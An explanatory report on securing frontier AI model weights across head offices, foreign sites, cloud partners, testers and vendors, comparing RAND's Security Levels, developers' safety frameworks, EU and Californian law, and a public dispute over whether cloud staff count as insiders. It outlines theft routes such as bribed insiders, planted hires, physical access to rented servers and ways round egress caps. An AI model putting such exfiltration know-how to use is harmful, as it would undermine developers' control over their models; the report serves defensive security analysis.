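# Keeping model weight security uniform across a developer's offices, partners and contractors

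## What are model weights, and who outside the head office can reach them?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, can spend hundreds of millions of dollars finding good values for these numbers. Once they are found, ordinary software can use them to run the model, so anyone who copies the weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

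Model weights are harder to protect than a single file in one locked place, because developers train and serve their models on machines that several cloud companies own. Developers also employ people in many countries and give outside testers, data-labelling firms and other vendors different kinds of partial access. Whether one security standard can hold across all these groups depends first on what each can reach.

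### One file, and no way to get it back

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by large tables of weights, layer by layer, and turns the result into a guess at the next piece of text. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve these guesses. The size of the finished file is the number of weights, also called parameters, times the bytes each one takes up.

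gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, has roughly 120 billion parameters. Its weights take up about 240 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, a common precision, or about 60 gigabytes at half a byte. Companies that keep their weights private seldom publish parameter counts, but a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters would take up two terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it out over a line of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, would stretch the same copy to 23 days if set at one megabyte per second, leaving time to notice the copying if someone is monitoring transfers.

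*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, treats having a model's weights as functionally equivalent to having trained it. Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), say more cautiously that "in some (though not all) cases" a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Their caution is fair, since running a large model takes many expensive chips. But foreign states, the thieves that worry people most, can get chips.

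Nobody can recall a copy of a model's weights once it is out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) makes this point about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a file down, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer cannot fix copies it does not run, and users can strip out the safeguards by training the model a little further on harmful examples. All of this applies to a stolen model too, so the developer cannot lock the thief out as it could by changing a stolen password. A thief, unlike a legitimate company, also has no reputation or licence to lose.

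A stolen copy's advantage over other models fades with time. Bengio and colleagues report that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If the gap stays that size, a stolen model would stop being exceptional fairly soon. It would still be just as dangerous in absolute terms, and a thief would presumably gain most from it in the first months.

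### Where the copies are

Take one model and follow it from training to retirement.

Training runs on a cluster of many thousands of chips, with the weights spread across them. The cluster saves a snapshot of the weights at intervals so a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. The late snapshots are nearly as good as the finished model. If the developer rents the cluster, these first copies are already in another company's building.

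Researchers then take copies to test and modify. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on protecting weights, remarked informally that weights were sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to move them back into data centres. Practice may have tightened since. Some research copies are more sensitive than the eventual product because they are "helpful-only" versions, which developers make without the usual safety filters for testing.

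Next, the developer's own people use the model for a period while the public cannot. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which staff could use from 24 February 2026 and the company announced on 7 April. Contractors and staff in foreign offices may also have access during this period. Someone abroad who can log in to the training cluster has the same access as a colleague at headquarters, even if no copy of the weights enters the country.

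Outside testers usually get access to a model before release too. Anthropic says it has worked with testers including the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the non-profit evaluator METR. It says external evaluations go through its API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model, so these testers can send inputs and read outputs without receiving the weights. Data-labelling vendors don't need the weights either. Their workers write examples or grade a model's answers, sometimes those of an unreleased model, and can do this through a web page.

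Releasing a model to the public increases the number of copies of its weights. A chip can only run weights that are in its memory, so every group of chips serving the public needs a complete set, and a popular model has many copies spread across many data centres. Delaney and colleagues judge that stealing a model still in internal use is probably at least as hard as stealing the weights of a public one, and possibly harder. One plausible reason is that fewer copies of the internal model exist.

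Many customers buy access to a model through a cloud company that resells it, rather than from the developer. The cloud company may serve the model from its own data centres and so have a copy of the weights, or it may pass each request to the developer and handle only the billing. These two arrangements can look identical to a customer.

Finally, the developer retires the model and ends the service, but the weights may well remain in storage, perhaps with fewer people thinking about them. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report who can still reach the weights of retired but highly capable models, which an inventory of live systems would miss.

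Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco. According to its transparency page of July 2026, it offers its Claude models through its own API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, and draws computing power from all three of those cloud companies. It describes this diversification as deliberate. Using several suppliers keeps Anthropic from depending on any one of them, but it also means relying on three sets of buildings and three workforces that Anthropic does not manage. OpenAI also rents from several companies, and by the end of 2025 had announced agreements with suppliers including Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. Google DeepMind is the exception, since its parent, Google, owns data centres and designs its own AI chips. It still works across borders, with its headquarters in London and its parent in California. OpenAI and Anthropic have both opened offices in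 London, Dublin and Tokyo.

### Four grades of access

"Access" covers too much in ordinary speech. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to count separately the people who can query a model, those who can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) and those who can reach the weights. That works well inside one company. Once partners come into the picture it helps to add the people who run the machines and the people who merely know things, and to treat fine-tuning as a form of use, because a customer who fine-tunes through the developer's service never sees the numbers. The grades are then:

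1. *Holding a copy.* The person or organisation can read the weights and carry them off. This is weight access in the full sense.
2. *Administering a machine that processes weights.* The person controls the operating system, or can open the case and service the hardware. An administrator has no business reading the weights but may be able to, in which case this grade turns into holding a copy. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated during processing, is an attempt to prevent that.
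3. *Using the model.* The person can send inputs and receive outputs, and nothing else. This is model access.
4. *Knowing internal details.* The person knows, for example, the network address at which an unreleased model answers, or has seen some of the developer's code.

Internal details help an intruder work out where to attack, even though they contain neither the weights nor a way to use the model. Some are also worth stealing for themselves. Thiergart pointed out that an algorithmic secret, such as a better training method, can be a couple of lines of code, and considered such secrets even harder to secure than weights. An egress limit that makes two terabytes take weeks to copy out would not stop someone from sending a few lines of text.

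The usual distribution looks roughly like this, though contracts vary and a single employee can move a party from one cell to another.

| Who | Holds a copy | Administers machines | Uses the model | Knows internal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff at head office | A minority | A minority | Yes, before release | Yes |
| Developer's staff in foreign offices | Depends on role | Depends on role | Yes, before release | Yes |
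| Cloud partner's staff | Not by design | Yes | As ordinary customers | Some |
| Outside testers | Rarely | No | Yes, often before release | Some |
| Data-labelling vendors and their contractors | No | No | Yes, sometimes before release | Some |
| Software vendors | No | Sometimes | Seldom | Some |
| Customers | No | No | Yes, after release | Little |

The cloud row is awkward because cloud staff work closer to the weights than most of the developer's own employees do, even though they don't need the weights and their employer does not intend them to have the weights. Vendors and testers are mostly in the right-hand columns, as are most of the known security failures at vendors.

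### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

According to Bengio and colleagues, there were no confirmed, publicly documented instances of weight theft as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a victim who does notice has reasons to keep quiet. The finding also leaves out leaks. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had shared only with approved researchers, appeared on a public file-sharing network without anyone having to break into Meta.

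The closest case since then is that of Fireworks AI, which hosts and trains models for more than 10,000 customers and suffered two intrusions in October 2026. In the first, someone used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. In the second, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines, and from there reached the machines and ran a job on them (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

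Fireworks AI said the losses for a limited set of accounts included "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Chinese-language summary by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, lists unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. Claims Journal ties the incomplete models to the first intrusion, but 杨 describes the second as the one that exposed more customer data, so the route to the weights is uncertain. None of these reports mentions a frontier developer's weights. They describe intruders reaching incomplete models at a hosting company, and a break-in at that company's cloud supplier, two steps away from the affected customers.

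Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is different from stealing weights, although news reports often call it theft. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. Distillation needs only model access, so even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented it. The copier ends up with a different model that imitates some of the original's abilities, and the developer can stop the distillation by closing the accounts.

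### Two meanings of "uniform"

A developer that promises the same security everywhere could mean that every site and partner follows the same list of controls (*identical controls*). It could also mean that each site would stop the same attacker from getting the weights, using whatever controls suit that site (*equal resistance*).

Giving every site identical controls is different from making every site equally hard to attack. Anthropic says that it protects its models with two-party controls, under which no one acts alone, as well as checks on each user and multifactor login. Imposing all of that on a labelling firm whose workers see only a web page would cost money without protecting any weights, because the firm has none. A developer can decide who enters a data centre that it runs itself, but it largely cannot do so in a rented one. Copying its own entry rules into the rental contract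 may achieve little, and encrypting the weights so that the landlord's staff cannot read them might achieve more. If both arrangements would defeat the same criminal group, the two sites are uniform in their resistance to attack, even though their controls differ.

Existing practice mixes the two. Anthropic holds all its suppliers to one code of conduct, which covers labour, sourcing, data protection and privacy. The code also requires them to hold their own suppliers to equivalent standards. Anthropic adds security terms, including independent audits and recognised certifications, only for vendors that store, process or host its data or infrastructure.

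To prevent theft of weights, it is better to make every site equally hard to steal from than to give every site identical controls, since a thief needs only one copy and will look for the easiest to take. RAND's Security Levels also support this aim, because each of the five levels is defined by the strongest attacker it should stop. However, equal resistance is harder to check. An auditor can tick off a list of identical controls in an afternoon, whereas two competent assessors can disagree about whether encrypted chips in a rented building protect weights as well as guards in an owned one.

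## What do published security standards ask of partners and remote sites?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five Security Levels and is based on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since used the levels in their policies. However, RAND calls the measures at each level "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and expects security teams to adapt them.

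### How RAND's levels work

RAND identified 38 ways a thief could get at model weights, several of them through partners or remote sites. A thief can attack a vendor that holds sensitive information, get hold of a device in another location, or find an extra, less guarded copy of the weights.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes:

1. Amateurs: one person with some skill, a few days and up to $1,000.
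2. Professional opportunists: one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000.
3. Crime syndicates and insiders: ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or someone who already has access.
4. Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in the kind of operation they can mount more than 100 times a year.
5. The most capable states, in the handful of operations to which they give top priority.

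The experts estimated the chance that a single attempt by each class of attacker would bring the attacker closer to the weights, assuming an average technology company with everyday security. For the third class, they put bribing or winning over an employee at 60 to 80 per cent. They put candidate placement, in which the attacker trains someone and gets them hired, at no more than 20 per cent for the third class and above 80 per cent for the fifth.

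Each of RAND's security levels is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. SL2 is meant to stop professional opportunists. Rented machines are acceptable at this level because RAND considers an ordinary cloud company's data centre sufficiently guarded. The developer must review each new vendor and apply the same requirements to every copy of the weights, including copies that researchers have made on other servers. SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

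From SL3 upwards the demands on outsiders and sites grow quickly. These are the main ones RAND recommends:

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors and supply chain | Suppliers who could reach sensitive material show security on a par with the developer's. No third-party service has access to the weights. | Third parties never enter the protected area. Experts audit the code in all hardware. Only approved applications run. | The developer builds software and hardware itself or takes them from an extremely reliable source. |
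| Staff vetting | Background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or sensitive systems. | An insider-threat programme to US government standard, with reliability checks like those for nuclear weapons staff. Vetting of investors. | Nobody works on the system alone. Senior officials and staff with sensitive access get physical protection. |
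| Physical sites | At least two locked doors or guard posts on every route in. Frequent sweeps for intruders, for example hourly, and routine sweeps for hidden devices. | Guards and digital systems on every route. No one or two people can get in without further approval. No phones or laptops nearby. | Several armed guards, frequent inspection of every device, and protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented information. |
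| Copies of the weights | A few centrally managed locations. Several people, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy, and at most 20 people can make one. | Physically separate storage, with hardware that caps how much data can leave. | A completely isolated network, or tamperproof modules that can run the model but cannot output its weights. |

SL3 is the first level that causes trouble for a developer with several cloud partners. RAND allows cloud storage at SL3, provided the network is dedicated to sensitive data and no other organisation shares the machines. But it also calls for the developer or a high-end security firm to handle physical security, "as opposed to" the building's owner. Cloud companies normally guard their own data centres, so taken literally, a rented building that passes at SL2 could fail at SL3 because its owner guards it.

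The rule that no third-party service may have access to the weights is also awkward for Anthropic, which offers its models through three cloud companies. Whether such an arrangement breaks the rule depends on what counts as access. The arrangement surely breaks the rule if the cloud company's own software loads the weights, but arguably doesn't if the company only supplies a sealed machine that runs the developer's software. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot meet SL4's storage requirements, though a more "boutique" one might. At a minimum, the developer's hardware would need its own room.

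The study covers foreign offices in much less detail. It sets no separate rules for them and mostly assumes a foreign state trying to take the weights in secret. RAND warns that organisations based in countries whose intelligence services operate forcefully on their own soil will find protection significantly harder than the study implies. The same should apply to a branch office in such a country, because an office that the police can enter on the thief's behalf is less secure than one with the same locks, screening and laptops that they can't.

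### One level for every copy

RAND's reasoning comes close to requiring uniform security, though RAND never states this as a principle. It points out that a comprehensively protected system can still lose its weights because a less secure copy exists elsewhere. By that reasoning, a developer's Security Level is that of its worst-protected copy, so a company with four SL3 sites and one SL2 site is at SL2.

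This requires equal resistance at every site but allows different controls. At SL3, RAND offers researchers three ways to work with weights. They can use reviewed software that makes extraction difficult, run any code they like on a server that lets out very little data, or work freely in a room with no outside connection. One site could use the first option and another the third.

The cap on outgoing data shows how hard it can be to apply a measure across many sites. At SL4, RAND suggests capping the data that leaves a protected area each year at a small share of the size of the weights, for example 5 per cent. It also advises developers to calculate that size at half a byte per weight, since a thief could shrink the file that far and still have a good model. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model would then count as 500 gigabytes, and a 5 per cent cap would allow 25 gigabytes a year,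 or about 800 bytes a second. Everyone the protected area serves would have to share that allowance, which is roughly 130 English words a second.

A busy commercial data centre would put out far more text than that. A developer could divide it into many small protected areas, each with its own allowance, but twenty areas at 5 per cent each could together let out a complete copy in a year. RAND says the threshold needs more research. Its experts disagreed sharply about such limits, with some calling them incredibly useful and others calling them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

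The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and had some disagreements over the details of SL3. They disagreed more about SL4 and SL5, where opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the view that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some experts insisted that the number of people authorised to access the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

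RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads, has been working on what a data centre at that level would need.

### Protecting what people know

Egress limits do little to protect training methods and other know-how, which RAND covered in a second study. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal this knowledge and defines five "insight security levels" for protecting it, in addition to the levels for weights. A developer first secures its models to a suitable level and then adds measures to protect what its people know.

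Such knowledge is very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. This knowledge is also scattered through code, documents, messages and conversations, so a thief may not need to touch the machines that hold the weights. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated threats from human intelligence, and from weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

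Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that fewer people and systems have access to all the information. The third insight level adds formal data classification, insider-threat programmes and supply-chain checks. At the fourth and fifth levels, a developer may have to shield buildings to stop signals leaking out, vet staff to government standards and restrict researchers' travel and communications.

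These last measures would fall hardest on companies with research teams in several countries. An engineer in Tokyo who may not discuss a training method with a colleague in London cannot really work on the same team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second. A developer could therefore hold all its sites to one standard for weights but let them differ in what they tell staff.

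### Anthropic's sentence about partners

Anthropic has written more directly than any other frontier developer about security on other companies' machines. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, set out an "ASL-3 Security Standard" for models above certain danger thresholds. The standard required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security criteria even in a partner's environment "that may have a different set of safeguards". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the requirement.

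This promise was a practical form of equal resistance, but a modest one. It required Anthropic to document something but placed no duty on the partner. Imposing one would have required a contract.

In October 2024 the company also published a non-binding list of the controls it planned for ASL-3, which is still on the policy's updates page (Anthropic 2026, last revised in May). Researchers would get tools that gave them no direct access to weights. Anyone who did need access would get it temporarily, with a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. For rented machines, Anthropic planned to write internal standards for configuring cloud services and to audit the configurations regularly. These measures would catch Anthropic's own mistakes in setting up a cloud account but would do little to protect the weights from a technician at the cloud company.

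In May 2025 the standard became narrower. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff whom a foreign government had recruited or coerced. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, including those no state had recruited or coerced. Eight days later Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

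Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It was concerned that many people would get hold of a model without safeguards, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's refusals, than through theft. It added that the employees who might be able to steal a model were too few to change the risk significantly.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because one theft can also reach many people if the thief posts the weights online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. The second depends on who counts as an insider. Few of Anthropic's own staff may be able to take a model, but the company's weights are also stored in buildings where other companies' staff work, and it is disputed whether those people are insiders. Either way, the change put ASL-3 below RAND's SL3 on this point, since stopping insiders is half of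 what defines SL3.

### What the current version says

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The policy no longer sets out detailed security standards for future models. Anthropic found lists of controls "overly rigid" and now prefers to say what a developer should be able to argue convincingly. It has also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

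Anthropic refers to RAND's scale only in its recommendations. It thinks developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can either replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons or automate AI research. In its own plans, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, completing ambitious security research projects, and logging all critical AI development work so that AI can search the records for threats, including from insiders. It does not commit to reaching a particular RAND Security Level.

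The sentence on partners' environments is gone. It most likely disappeared in the rewrite, since none of the revisions Anthropic records after February touches on the subject. It would now be hard to hold the company to the old wording, because its promise to maintain protections at least as robust as ASL-3 is tied to the measures it announced in May 2025, and the specifics may change. Documenting partners' environments was part of the ASL-3 standard, so one could still argue that the duty survives.

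The policy contains little else on outside parties and nothing on foreign offices. The official in charge of the policy reviews major contracts, "e.g., deployment partnerships", for consistency with it. The policy mentions contractors once, in Anthropic's recommendation that developers of models able to automate research restrict and monitor both employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO". It also suggests central control over third-party applications as a precaution against opportunistic theft.

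Some of the detail has moved into other documents. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and has to maintain the protections described there or report noteworthy changes. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a section on model weight security. These reports may give outsiders more current information than a fixed standard would. They also let the company describe what it is currently doing, whereas the 2024 policy specified what it had to achieve everywhere.

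Anthropic can do more than its policy requires. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Holding a model back probably limits the number of copies, but existing copies still need guarding.

### Other developers

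The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires security controls for any model that reaches what the company calls High capability. These include managing access, securing the supply chain and auditing. The framework doesn't tie the controls to one of RAND's levels, and it has no sentence about partners like Anthropic's old one, although OpenAI rents from more cloud companies than almost anyone.

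Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly than the others. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 recommends security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. These levels indicate which attackers a given model should be safe from. But they are only recommendations, and they vary by model, not by location. The framework doesn't specify whether a model that should have SL3 security must have it in every building. This gap matters less for Google than for its rivals because Google owns so many of the buildings it uses.

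Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 promises to protect its most dangerous models against hacking and theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The commercial condition would allow many exceptions. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 instead describes security sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This test is easy to understand and could apply at any site, but it leaves out the foreign states at the top of RAND's scale.

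### What the law requires

The most detailed official text is the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and a provider can use the code to show that it complies. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

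Under that chapter, a developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers. Whether they also include states depends on what the developer's models can do. An earlier draft named RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final text lets the developer choose the level.

Several of the chapter's measures apply beyond head office, including at sites the developer doesn't own. The developer must keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, so a rented data centre in another country belongs in it. The developer must also encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and use confidential computing where appropriate. It must limit who can enter the data centres and have them inspected. It must also run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access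 to the weights.

A developer may also replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective, for instance because its infrastructure is unusual. The code therefore comes close to equal resistance, since it sets one goal for the model, requires a complete list of places, and lets the developer choose the means. It does not say that each place must meet the goal separately, but a developer that named insiders as a threat in its goal and left them unchecked at one data centre would struggle to argue that it had met the goal. The chapter also leaves a gap by exempting any model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

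California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". "Unreleased" presumably includes the weights of a model that the public can use but not download. The law sets no minimum level of security, does not specify which attackers developers must defend against, and does not mention cloud companies or foreign sites.

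SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that wrote "every partner meets our baseline" into its framework would have to make that true, which gives its lawyers a reason to leave the promise out. Anthropic deals with such legal requirements in separate compliance documents and keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary.

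California's duty to report incidents is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied a frontier model from a partner's data centre and no one was hurt, the theft would not appear to require a report under that heading.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow the Californian model, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 it is not yet binding.

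### How far anyone is committed

| Document | Covers partners' machines, contractors and foreign sites? | Names an attacker level? | Demands equal protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Suppliers and cloud machines; no separate rules for foreign sites | Yes, five | In effect, for every copy of the weights; not binding |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026 | Supply chain; staff travel at the top levels | Yes, five | No |
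| Anthropic, May 2025 | Partners' machines, expressly | Yes, leaving out sophisticated insiders | Same criteria on partners' machines |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Contractors, in recommendations to the industry | SL4, in recommendations to the industry | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Supply chain | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Not separately | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | No |
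| Meta, February 2025 | Not separately | No | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not separately | Motivated non-state actors | No |
| EU code, in use | All locations that store weights; contractors | The developer chooses, within limits | One goal per developer; means may differ |
| SB 53, in force | Not separately | No | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Not separately | No | No |

No developer in the table has publicly committed to one baseline for all its offices, partners and contractors. Anthropic came closest, but later removed the sentence. The companies may well do more in private. Cloud contracts are confidential, and security teams have good reasons not to publish details of their defences. But outsiders can't easily rely on a private arrangement, and the company can change it without telling them.

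The EU code now does the most to push each signatory towards a single standard across its sites, mainly because it requires a register of every place where the company's weights are stored. A company that keeps this register will at least know which site is the weakest. The code cannot ensure that the standard is high, because the developer largely decides which attackers to guard against. Two signatories could both comply while protecting similar models to quite different levels.

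Almost all of these texts are about weights. The exception is RAND's SL3 rule that suppliers with access to any sensitive material should match the developer's own security. Most of the other commitments would place few or no security requirements on a labelling firm, because it holds no weights.

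## Do a cloud provider's staff count as outsiders or insiders?

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. He said Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from corporate spies but kept copies in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it. Two Anthropic employees replied, and much of the exchange was about whether the people who run a rented data centre are "insiders".

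### Habryka's argument

The policy in force at the time was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

1. *Anthropic promised protection against corporate spies.* Models under its ASL-3 standard had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's list of these attackers included "corporate espionage teams".
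2. *Neither exemption covers a cloud company.* Anthropic had exempted "sophisticated insiders", which Habryka took to mean its own people. It had also exempted about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, able to build attacks on previously unknown software flaws. A company raiding its own data centre would need no such flaws, Habryka argued, and if Amazon and Google belonged on that list, so would far more than ten organisations.
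3. *The weights are in ordinary data centres of all three companies.* Habryka inferred this from the many regions in which Amazon and Google offer Claude, and from Microsoft's announcement that it would offer it too.
4. *A senior executive could arrange physical access.* The cloud company controls the cameras and entry logs. It could alter a log, or direct a new Claude server to a machine of its choosing, and Anthropic would have little means of checking.
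5. *A competent team with the machine in its hands could get the weights out.* Habryka considers it extremely difficult to protect a computer's memory from someone with unlimited physical access. He pointed to a paper in which Anthropic itself had described what data centres would need, most of which was not yet standard practice.

If all five hold, Anthropic was not doing what it had promised. Habryka wanted to know whether the policy meant anything. He did not call Anthropic's conduct especially reckless, and he wasn't sure whether good security at Anthropic is good for the world.

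The claim that the cloud provider holds a copy of the weights was weakest for Microsoft. Anthropic's documentation for the Microsoft launch described the models as running on Anthropic's own infrastructure, with Microsoft handling access and billing, so Microsoft may not have held a copy at launch. By July 2026 Anthropic was also using Microsoft's computing power, so the claim has probably become true since then.

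The last premise drew the most technical objections. Amazon, for instance, says it designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data. One commenter complained that Habryka had not named a specific attack or shown why existing controls would fail to stop it. The commenter added that the same cloud companies host top-secret work for the US government and presumably know something about insider threats. Habryka answered that Claude runs mostly in the companies' normal data centres, which they had not built to keep out their own executives.

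### What Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to all environments where it deploys models, including cloud environments, and had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the three companies could extract the weights, even if a senior executive was behind the attempt. According to Habryka, Clinton replied very briefly that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

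Clinton's two answers are compatible, but the second makes the first much less reassuring. Anthropic can apply one standard in every building and still be exposed to each building's owner if the standard doesn't cover owners.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the threat was out of scope. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies who have authorised access, and cited the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose definition covers contractors and vendors. He thought the category was natural because people with authorised access are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work, and a company has its own motives to limit their number and vet them.

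Karnofsky also thought the gap mattered little in practice. At that level of AI capability, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought security that stops most opportunistic attackers would contain them. He doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners. He also doubted that their executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI is far more capable.

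Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people about the wording, and said that none of them shared Karnofsky's reading. He estimated that under that reading 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders, while he and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic's staff would outnumber the outsiders in the category, and that he did not think thousands of people at partners had authorised access to weights.

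Habryka's larger figure covers people who can get at a machine that processes weights, whereas Karnofsky meant people with permission to access the weights themselves. Neither showed how he arrived at his estimate, so both are best treated as guesses.

### What follows from each definition

In its footnote, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as insiders who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". It did not specify whose employees could be insiders, and whether Habryka's conclusion follows depends on that.

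| Who is a "sophisticated insider"? | Are the cloud company's staff exempt? | Did Anthropic break its promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access to systems that process weights | No | Yes, if a raid by the cloud company would succeed |
| Anyone with access to such systems, whoever employs them | Yes, if they can reach the machines | No, but the promise leaves out the people closest to the weights |
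| Anyone with permission to access the weights themselves | Only the few with permission | Yes, if a raid by staff without permission would succeed |

Karnofsky first defended something like the second definition, then moved to the third. He wrote that he had associated sophisticated insiders with authorised access to weights, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the policy referred to systems instead. If only people with authorised access to weights count as insiders, a technician who can open the server but has no permission to read the weights would be an attacker Anthropic had promised to stop.

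This distinction makes the exemption much narrower, so Habryka's argument applies again. If Anthropic had to stop most of the people who could carry out a raid, the dispute is about engineering rather than the meaning of "insider". Karnofsky guessed that people without permission would find it quite difficult to get the weights out. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said this wasn't his call and he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought the protection was unlikely to be that good, and neither could settle the matter in public.

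The third definition still doesn't make clear whether the executive who orders the raid is an insider or an outsider. He may never touch a server, and presumably has no permission to look at the weights. Habryka wondered whether Karnofsky would have to count Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as an authorised insider, which would be strange because he heads a rival. Karnofsky disagreed, and pointed out that Anthropic would still treat a theft as a security incident even if the thief was out of scope.

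The policy's wording supports Habryka's reading of "insider". Anthropic listed "internal employees" among the attackers it meant to stop, dealt with partners' environments in a separate sentence, and justified its May 2025 exclusion by citing the small number of "employees" who might be able to steal a model. A commenter who searched RAND's study of weight security found that it also almost always mentions only employees when discussing insiders. Karnofsky's reading is fairly common among security professionals, but a reader would have had trouble inferring it from the policy.

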